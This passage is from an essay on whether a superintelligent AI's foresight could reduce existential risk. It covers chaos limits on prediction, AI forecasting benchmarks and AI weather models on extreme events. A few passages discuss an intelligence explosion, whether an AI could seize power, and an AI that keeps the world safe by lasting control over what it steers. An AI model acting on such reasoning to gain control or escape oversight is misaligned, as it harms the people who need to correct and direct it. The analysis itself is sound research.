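Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Another reader fairly asked how they could know this if the risks were so uncertain, since their claim also compares two futures that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that the burden of proof should fall on people who want the state to limit others' freedom, but that is a principle about legitimate government and doesn't show which world is safer.

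### Choosing without a ranking

Some people treat deep uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of the fallacy of arguing that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replies that if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax.

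Cowen's defenders could say that things rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. Alexander answers that the probability we get depends on which past events we count. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, but he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced the one before it. That is a crude summary of human evolution, though he offers it only to show how easily someone can choose cases that put the probability of extinction near 0% or near 100%.

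Arguing that we shouldn't build an aligned AI because we have no idea what it would fail to foresee is the same fallacy as arguing that we should build it for that reason. Refusing to build the AI also has unknown effects, such as leaving people without a warning of the next pandemic. DiGiovanni doesn't give inaction special status either. If the two worlds can't be compared, both the original objection to building the AI and the claim that it would make us safer fail.

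People still have to choose, and several critics of DiGiovanni's argument think this settles the matter, because anyone who chooses is acting on a bet, whatever they say about ranges. DiGiovanni rightly replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one option over the other. The critics have a stronger argument, which is that forecasters do better than chance on difficult political questions even though they can't list everything that might happen. Perhaps their best guesses about larger questions are better than nothing too. DiGiovanni doubts that success at predicting wars and elections carries over to a world transformed by superintelligence, where our guesses might reflect our biases more than the facts.

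A best guess can depend heavily on how we make it, as the ranges in the earlier example show. We could treat every figure in a range as equally likely, or we could spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%.

| How we spread belief over each range | Chance of surviving 1,000 years with the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
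| Evenly over the figures | 9% | 13% |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude | 40% | 24% |

Both methods look reasonable, but they rank the two worlds in opposite ways. Over a single century, treating all the figures as equally likely still favours the world without the AI, by 77% to 63%, while the other method gives 83% for both. The coloured books raised the same problem. Alexander recommends giving a statement a probability of 50% when we are totally uncertain about it, but that doesn't determine how to spread our belief over a range of risks. We need evidence about the AI or the baseline that makes one spread more reasonable than the other.

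Greaves is less worried about best guesses than DiGiovanni is. She thinks it may turn out that a rational person settles on a probability and acts on it. When people choose careers or decide whether to have children, they often have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most still decide. But they can learn from millions of other people's careers and families, so a best guess about the first superintelligence would deserve less confidence, even if it was the only guide available.

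Some reasons for or against building an AI don't depend on knowing which world is safer. DiGiovanni points out that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still apply when we are clueless about total consequences. A developer who doesn't know whether an AI will make the world safer can still tell the public that. Häggström's objection to gambling with people's lives without their consent would also still apply, and it might be stronger if the developer couldn't tell them the odds.

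## What no intelligence can predict, and how to act without a prediction

A better forecaster could learn some of what people don't know about future dangers, but no intelligence could learn the rest. How far an AI could lower the miss rate therefore depends on why each danger is hard to foresee.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares how much intelligence helps in three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so extra intelligence doesn't help. It helps a lot in chess, where the best computers have been stronger than the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back to the flippers.

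### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly a pinball becomes unpredictable. He simplifies the game to a flat, frictionless board with three disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. Following the ball takes only simple geometry, so a superintelligence would have no hidden rules to discover.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, which differ by at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles the difference, so by the time the balls have crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before. With these measurements, that is a factor of five for every bounce:

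**error after *N* bounces ≥ 5^*N* × initial error**

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. If two balls start this far apart, the gap between their paths grows about 244 million times over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm, so one could hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it completely. Better equipment can't get around this, because quantum mechanics makes a ball's speed less certain the more precisely we fix its position. If we fixed the position to within less than an atom's width, the uncertainty in speed would spoil the forecast after a similar number of bounces.

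We can rearrange the formula to find how many bounces are predictable. If an error of 2 cm is too much, that number is log(2 cm / initial error) / log 5. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives about three bounces, one accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre gives six, and one accurate to the width of an atom gives 12. The number of bounces grows only with the logarithm of precision, so measuring 1,000 times more precisely always adds about four.

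The same is true of other chaotic systems, because their errors also grow exponentially, although this may take seconds or millennia. In weather forecasting, the horizon has moved slowly. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that five-day forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. That is a gain of about one day per decade, while computers became enormously faster. Heninger and Johnson suspect that such steady progress comes from applying exponentially growing computing power to an exponentially harder problem.

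The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the pinball table. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a nearly perfect model, with a tenth of today's error in its starting data, would extend forecasts by at most five days. They defended the estimate against two critics of their methods in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). If errors grew as they do on the pinball table, every further tenfold reduction in the starting error would add another five days. But meteorologists have long thought that the smallest errors grow fastest, in which case each reduction adds less time than the one before. If each added half as much, the gains would be 5 days, then 2.5, then 1.25, and would never total more than 10.

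A recent experiment suggests that the usual limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts may be too low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting data for GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after more than 30 days. The adjustments required knowing the outcome, and nobody knows whether forecasters could find such starting data in time to use it. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

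*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If GraphCast shares this weakness, it could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Even a forecast horizon of a month would be far too short for many precautions.

### Chaos, missing data and missing theory

Chaos is only one reason people fail to foresee a danger. They may lack data because nobody has looked in the right place, or they may lack a theory that connects the data to the outcome. Greater intelligence is most useful for finding theories. It can also learn more from existing data, but somebody still has to collect the data that is missing.

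| Danger | What mainly limits prediction | What would improve warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Missing data about undiscovered objects | More telescopes |
| Volcanic eruptions | Missing data from underground | More sensors near volcanoes |
| Earthquakes | Missing data from inside faults, perhaps missing theory | Deeper measurements and a better account of how rock breaks |
| Hurricanes, solar storms | Chaos | Better measurements, with small returns |
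| Pandemics | Missing data about viruses and early cases, and chance | Regular testing of animals and people |
| Deliberate attacks | Secrecy, and attackers who change their plans | Watching materials and preparations |
| Unknown technologies | Missing theory | Research, which may itself be dangerous |

Asteroids are the best understood of these dangers. Astronomers estimate that about 960 asteroids roughly a kilometre or more across have orbits that bring them near Earth. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) puts the catalogue at about 95% complete, and none of the known objects threatens Earth in the next 100 years. That leaves roughly 50 undiscovered, and a superintelligence couldn't locate them without a telescope.

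Asteroid orbits are also chaotic, because a close pass by a planet magnifies tiny differences between possible paths. These differences take decades to grow large for some asteroids and tens of thousands of years for others. Astronomers may have no idea where along its orbit an asteroid will be in a few centuries. But they still know the shape of the orbit, and the asteroid can't hit Earth unless the two orbits nearly meet. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues simulated the known objects for 1,000 years and found that only about 150 would ever have orbits passing within 1.5 million kilometres of Earth's during that time. Astronomers can give the rest a much lower priority without predicting their positions. However, the study ran only 21 simulations per asteroid, so it could easily have missed small chances of a closer approach.

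The flow of rock deep inside the Earth may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it take at least 100,000 years to grow substantially, so chaos there hardly affects volcano forecasts on a human timescale. Eruptions also usually have warning signs. Earthquakes are harder to predict, partly because it is difficult to measure what is happening inside a fault, and partly because the slow movement of the Earth's interior ends in rock breaking suddenly.

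Chaos limits forecasts most clearly for hurricanes, droughts and solar storms. These can be terrible but are very unlikely to kill a large share of humanity. The dangers that could, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and new weapons, depend mostly on what people do.

People are partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that chaotic activity in nerve cells typically magnifies errors in less than a second. In those respects, even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Much human behaviour can still be predicted without simulating a brain. For example, we can expect a general to defend his capital. An AI might be unable to predict the moment a leader will order an attack but still notice months of preparations for it.

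Attackers pose another problem because they can respond to the forecast. AI Impacts makes this point about financial markets, where traders who find a pattern erase it by trading on it. A terrorist group that learned which purchases an AI was monitoring would buy something else. More intelligence would help the AI, but it would also help attackers who had a similar system.

A detailed warning about an unknown technology can create the danger it describes. To predict exactly how a new weapon would work, an AI would have to design most of it, and somebody could steal the design. A vaguer warning, such as one that a line of research looks risky, would be safer but easier to ignore.

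### Can an AI think its way to better forecasts?

Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if an AI tried to overcome these limits by redesigning itself, this would soon stop working. He is arguing against Bostrom's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement equals effort divided by "recalcitrance", the resistance to further improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is eventually only linear.

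He then examines recalcitrance for prediction in particular. His ideal forecaster starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and revises it as data arrive using Bayes' rule:

***P*(hypothesis | data) = *P*(data | hypothesis) × *P*(hypothesis) / *P*(data)**

Such a forecaster could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
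- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- It could get better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from the world outside.

Benthall concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data to predict better. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data. He says his argument doesn't decisively rule out an intelligence explosion.

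The argument is right about the limits of prediction, but it doesn't establish how far below them we are now. Perfect use of the data people already have might reveal a great deal. The ideal forecaster also starts with every possible hypothesis, most of which real forecasters have never thought of. So a new theory can improve real forecasts without new data, as when someone explains measurements that have puzzled scientists for years. And an aligned AI wouldn't have to rely on self-modification alone, since people could build the telescopes and laboratories it asked for.

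### Does the advantage shrink over time?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, claim that superior intelligence helps less with predictions further into the future. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but neither can do much better than the seasonal average for a date several months away. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in economics and politics, where many people interact and small events can have large effects.

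Barak and Edelman support the claim with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman think that executives and politicians make longer-term decisions, and that if those decisions depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

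People with AI tools for short-term tasks could probably compete with an AI that made its own long-term plans, according to one analysis of whether an AI could seize power. If AI's advantage in foresight is also mostly short-term, an aligned superintelligence might be much better than people at predicting an outbreak next month but hardly better at predicting a war in thirty years.

AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but disputes several steps in the argument. The length of time matters less than how chaotic the system is, since asteroids can be predicted much further ahead than weather. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can also be very hard to find, so performing as well as possible may still take great skill. The Swedish figures may also reflect companies accepting somewhat lower test scores in exchange for charisma. AI Impacts thinks people with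 narrow AI probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because many things people predict badly are not inherently unpredictable.

The disagreement seems to be about how much predictable structure people have yet to find. Chaos doesn't settle this, because it limited prediction in 1800 too, and people have since become far better at predicting eclipses, epidemics and the strength of bridges. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would gain little has to show that few useful discoveries remain. The Swedish data can't show that, because they compare people whose abilities are much closer to one another's than to a superintelligence's.

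### Steering instead of predicting

Some people can play pinball for a very long time even though nobody can predict more than 12 bounces. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the board. He treats this as a way of coping with a limit on skill. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's post thought the more important lesson was that intelligence is pushing events towards the outcomes one wants, and that prediction is only one means of doing so.

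Frequent corrections can replace long forecasts. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course just as precisely. If the error grows exactly fivefold per bounce, it reaches 12.5 mm after three bounces and 62.5 mm after four. By correcting the ball every third bounce, the player could keep the error below 20 mm indefinitely without predicting more than three bounces ahead.

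Another reader of the post said chaotic systems can be steered, because a very weak push at the right moment can have a large effect. An asteroid's sensitivity to small pushes makes its distant future uncertain, and can also make it easier to deflect if people start early. But the push has to be precise, and others pointed out that the control lasts only as long as somebody keeps intervening. AI Impacts makes the same point about seeding clouds to influence the weather, which would need new adjustments every day. People can also resist the steering. An AI that kept the world safe by constant steering would need lasting access to whatever it steered, and the danger could return if it stopped.

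Preparing faster can also substitute for predicting further ahead. Suppose an outbreak becomes predictable 10 days ahead, but a defence takes 100 days to prepare. If forecasting errors grow tenfold every 10 days, predicting the outbreak 90 days earlier would require data a billion times more accurate. Cutting the preparation time to 10 days would work just as well. An AI that helped people make vaccines quickly might therefore save more lives than one that tried to predict every outbreak.

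The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, study this trade-off mathematically. Their decision-maker has to keep a choice *X*, such as the height of a sea wall, close to a target θ that moves unpredictably. In each period she loses

**½(*X* − θ)² + ½α(change in *X*)²**

The first term is the cost of being badly adapted to present conditions. The second is the cost of adjusting, which rises with the square of the change, so one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total. Long-range forecasts therefore help, because they let her start adjusting early. Each period, she receives new forecasts for every future period.

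In a draft paper, Millner and Heyen (2018) examine how a decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy between the near and distant future. She would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and almost none into those more than ten periods ahead, even if adjusting her decisions was very expensive. This is because an accurate short-range forecast makes up for earlier errors once an event comes close. If each forecast is instead valued separately, long-range forecasts can wrongly appear to be the most valuable.

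Their result supports the view that people can manage many dangers without seeing far ahead, but it assumes that a mistake in one direction does as much harm as the same mistake in the other, and that there is always another period in which to adjust. Both assumptions fit catastrophes badly. A sea wall built too high only wastes money, while one built too low can let a town flood, and nobody can adjust after an extinction. The model also assumes that the decision-maker doesn't affect the conditions she is adapting to. Millner and Heyen say this makes it suitable for a town adapting to climate change but less so for the world deciding how much to emit. A superintelligence would probably change the world it was trying to predict more than any town could.

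Some decisions also can't be adjusted later. In an example from the American Economic Association's summary, farmers have to choose their crops at the start of the season and can't change them if the weather turns out badly. Launching a superintelligence could be a similar decision. If so, short-range forecasts can't replace a longer view in the case where long-range consequences matter most.

### Plans that work whatever happens

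People can also choose plans that don't depend on facts they can't predict. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's post suggested asking an aligned AI for plans instead of predictions, because a good planner would avoid relying on unpredictable things. For example, engineers can design a building to survive the next earthquake without knowing its date, as long as they know roughly how strong earthquakes in the region can be.

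Heninger and Johnson note that in simple chaotic systems, we can forecast how often different outcomes occur even if we can't say when. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but people can still build drains for the usual amount of rain. In more complicated systems, the frequencies can also change unpredictably, so a drain built for past rainfall may be too small.

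Some protection works without a forecast. Large stores of food would help whether a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact darkened the sky. Such resilience lowers the damage in the formula for expected loss, rather than the miss rate. It works less well against dangers nobody has imagined, since a refuge that protects people from fallout may not protect them from an unknown pathogen. People can store food and strengthen buildings without a superintelligence. The more they do, the less the AI's foresight adds, although the AI might design better protection or make it much cheaper.

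### When the ceiling is the same for everyone

Dangers that no intelligence could foresee don't count against the AI unless it makes them more likely, but they reduce how much it can help us. The table uses the earlier invented baseline of 0.02 threats a year, of which people miss 10%, and assumes that every missed threat is fatal to humanity. It shows the best any AI could do by foresight alone, which is to catch every foreseeable threat.

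| Share of threats nobody could foresee | Yearly risk with a perfect forecaster | Rise in threats that would cancel the gain | Launch risk that would cancel it over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 20 times | 17% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 5 times | 15% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2 times | 10% |
| 8% | 0.16% | 1.25 times | 4% |

If most of the threats people miss are ones they could have foreseen, a better forecaster can make up for a large rise in threats or a fairly risky launch. If people already catch nearly every threat that anyone could foresee, even a perfect forecaster adds little, and a small increase in danger from the AI outweighs that benefit. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. For natural dangers, missing data seems to matter more than chaos, which suggests that few misses are unavoidable. Secrecy and undiscovered technologies make the answer much less clear for dangers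 that people create.

The AI could also create unforeseeable threats, for example through experiments with advanced physics. In the baseline, people miss one threat every 500 years on average. If the AI's presence added one unforeseeable and fatal threat every 500 years, the yearly risk would be as high as in the baseline even if the AI stopped every other threat.

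## How well AI systems forecast today, and what is known about rare events

A perfect forecaster shows the most that foresight could achieve. An actual AI's contribution depends on how well it predicts compared with people. Researchers have measured this mainly on questions that are answered within months, such as who will win an election or how many cars a company will sell. On these questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. Researchers have much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast catastrophes.

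### Scores on ordinary questions

Many forecasting contests use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Before the 2026 Senate election in Iowa, a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance of winning. Prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 43% chance. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. Across 16 Senate races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket averaged 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored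 Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which counts the then undecided race in Alaska as a Democratic win.

ForecastBench uses an adjusted version of this score to compare AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

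Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction sites where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many are about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. But the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty, and that adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The margins of error also overlap, and the institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

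Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though superforecasters do better in teams. It also pointed out that one older model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so the model may just have been repeating other people's forecasts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined how much ForecastBench's entrants add to market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 points, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price unchanged would have scored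 about 71.

The baseline models are weaker than the leading systems, and the human forecasters also saw the prices, so this criticism doesn't overturn the finding of parity. But it limits what we can infer about catastrophes, because a danger nobody has noticed has no market price, and improving a crowd's estimate is a different skill from finding something the crowd has missed.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between bots and professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of ten leading bots by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring, the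 professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance causes most of the remaining error, so people are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a good test of whether human ability is a natural ceiling, and expects a decisive answer within about two years. We would see a tie between AI and trained people now whether AI is levelling off at the human level or just passing it.

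An AI that forecasts only as accurately as people do could still miss fewer dangers, because its forecasts are quick and cheap. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, asked one system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8, whereas human superforecasters might need weeks and charge thousands of dollars. People miss some dangers because they judge them badly, and others because nobody has time to look. An AI no better than a human expert could watch thousands of laboratories, border disputes and disease reports at once. The contests don't measure this advantage, because the organizers supply all the questions.

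### Harder questions than the contests ask

A warning is most useful if it comes with advice about how to reduce the danger. That advice requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a war is if two countries sign a treaty and how likely it is if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

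Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Countries may sign treaties mainly when relations are already improving, so war could be less likely after a treaty even if the treaty does nothing. To find the treaty's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that are otherwise alike. AI systems can consider many more combinations of circumstances than people can, but Alexander knows of no study of how well this works.

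Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. This unprecedented event was good news for mathematics, but early warning of dangers from new AI systems will require better forecasts of what those systems can do.

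### When more capable models forecast worse

Models tested on ForecastBench give the probability that an event will happen. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked for a range of possible figures instead and found that this can reverse the models' ranking. They tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured the correlation between forecasting accuracy and score on a general capability index. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

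Their first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers stopped games between AI players partway through and gave language models a written report on each game. The models then forecast quantities such as a player's treasury or population. They gave five figures for each quantity, including a 90th percentile, the level they thought the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. On yes/no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45.

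At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for the four quantities that often collapse (treasury, territory, population and number of cities). It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score.

To find the cause, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission, then declined. They gave the models 60 steps of growth as plain numbers, without saying that the numbers described a disease, and had them forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. On control series that rose in a straight line and then crashed in the same way, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. The reversal therefore appears when accelerating growth comes before a crash, and crashes alone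 don't cause it.

The same pattern appeared in data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those cases because the growth had ended abruptly. Measles was a fairer test because they used every usable season in each American state from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, for a total of 1,339 state-seasons. The models received the first 12 weeks of each season and forecast the rest. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

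Scoring only yes/no questions can completely hide a poor forecast of extreme outcomes. In an invented example, two models both give a 20% chance that an outbreak will exceed 2,000 cases, but model A's 90th percentile is 5,000 cases and model B's is 500,000. The outbreak ends at 800 cases, so both models have a Brier score of 0.04 on the yes/no question. When the outcome falls below the forecast 90th percentile, the standard penalty is a tenth of the difference, which is 420 for A and 49,920 for B.

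Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it penalizes B's exaggeration. When they converted the models' ranges in the game test into yes/no forecasts, the more capable models again scored better, although the underlying forecasts were the same.

The capable models' low estimates were about as accurate as those of weaker models, but their high estimates extended the growth too far. The study therefore doesn't show that capable models are worse at allowing for a crash. In an epidemic, their mistake leads to a false alarm, not a missed catastrophe. If the outbreak in the example had reached 400,000 cases, the penalty would have been 10,000 for B and 355,500 for A, because the penalty for a percentile that is too low is nine-tenths of the gap. Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern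 in the measles data. The stronger models' high estimates were closer to the real peaks in severe seasons but much too high in the many ordinary ones.

An AI that tends to expect growth to continue might miss fewer epidemics than people do. But people might stop listening after a few false alarms, and they could waste vaccines and hospital beds on outbreaks that were about to end. The same tendency is more dangerous when the disaster is a crash, such as a fall in house prices, because a forecaster who expects prices to keep rising has less reason to prepare.

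More knowledge only sometimes improves forecasts. Telling the models that they were forecasting COVID-19 in a particular country made the more capable ones better again. Telling them which hyperinflation they were forecasting made no difference, even though they recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

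Both model size and later training seem to contribute. The researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without training to follow instructions. On epidemics that crashed, this training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. In most of the tests, the researchers limited how much the models could reason before answering, but models that reasoned normally did no better in the game test, where the reversal was stronger. Developers have since released more capable models, so the pattern may not hold for today's best systems.

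### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is better for studying extremes, because forecasters make predictions for the whole planet every day and soon find out whether they were right. Traditional weather models calculate future weather from the laws of physics, which also apply to unprecedented storms. AI weather models learn from past weather, so they might fail when an event is more extreme than any in their training data.

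Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model could forecast gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but absent from the record. To create artificial gray swans, they removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above from weather data for 1979 to 2015, which took out a quarter of the data. They trained a model called FourCastNet on the rest and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

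Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, and in these data a Category 5 storm falls below 970 hectopascals. Versions of the model trained on all the data forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. In versions trained without strong tropical storms, the forecast pressure barely went below 980. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken. They forecast that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would be a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and gave no sign that the forecast was wrong.

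Removing a quarter of the data at random did not do the same harm, so the missing storms were the cause. The versions trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather as well as the others, so an average score would not have revealed the fault.

In another version of the experiment, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean. The model then predicted that storms there would strengthen, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, since different physical processes drive them. An AI may therefore cope with a danger that is new to one place if it has learned from similar cases elsewhere, but fail if the danger is new everywhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same distinction to the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

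### Who misses more records?

Two later studies compared AI models with physics-based ones on record-breaking weather and reached opposite conclusions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading European physics-based model consistently beat several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset", meaning their training data.

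Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair, because those AI models give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, the best forecast by that standard is 35°C, which is below a 38°C record. A single run of a physics-based model instead gives one of the possible outcomes, so it sometimes predicts a record.

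Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that each produce about 50 or 60 different forecasts for the same day. They used temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a record when the temperature passed the highest for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. A system missed a record completely if the actual temperature was above all its forecasts.

| System | Records missed completely, against weather analyses | Against readings from weather stations |
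|---|---|---|
| Physics-based forecasts | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| Two AI models | 9–21% | 50–52% |

In the first comparison, simple statistical corrections reduced the physics-based forecasts' misses to 9–16%, about the same as the AI models'. The AI models still gave better probabilities. For records three days ahead, the better AI model's Brier score was 24% lower than that of the raw physics-based forecasts, while the corrections lowered it by 14%.

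These results are strong evidence that AI can help forecast extreme heat, but they depend partly on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. When Wessel and colleagues used an older reconstruction of the weather, the AI models lost most of their lead and sometimes fell behind. The study also covers only one year and one kind of extreme, and even the AI models missed about half the heat records at weather stations.

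The study also uses "record-breaking" in a fairly mild sense. It counted almost 800,000 records in one year because it treated each small area and time separately. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid and appear many times in the AI's training data. These findings are therefore compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose model failed on storms stronger than any in its training data from the tropics.

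Forecasts of real cyclones are also improving. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model they tested predicted a storm's path better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, trained on a special database of past cyclones, seems to have overcome this weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it beats even specialized physics-based models on intensity. Training on more examples evidently helps a great deal, but human extinction has no past examples to train on.

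### Why no contest can settle the matter

At a yearly chance *r*, the probability of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)^*n*, as in the earlier sum for repeated risks of ruin. It has to be under 5% before we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, so the number of uneventful years must be at least

***n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3/*r***

For a rate of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant throughout, which is implausible for any danger that depends on technology.

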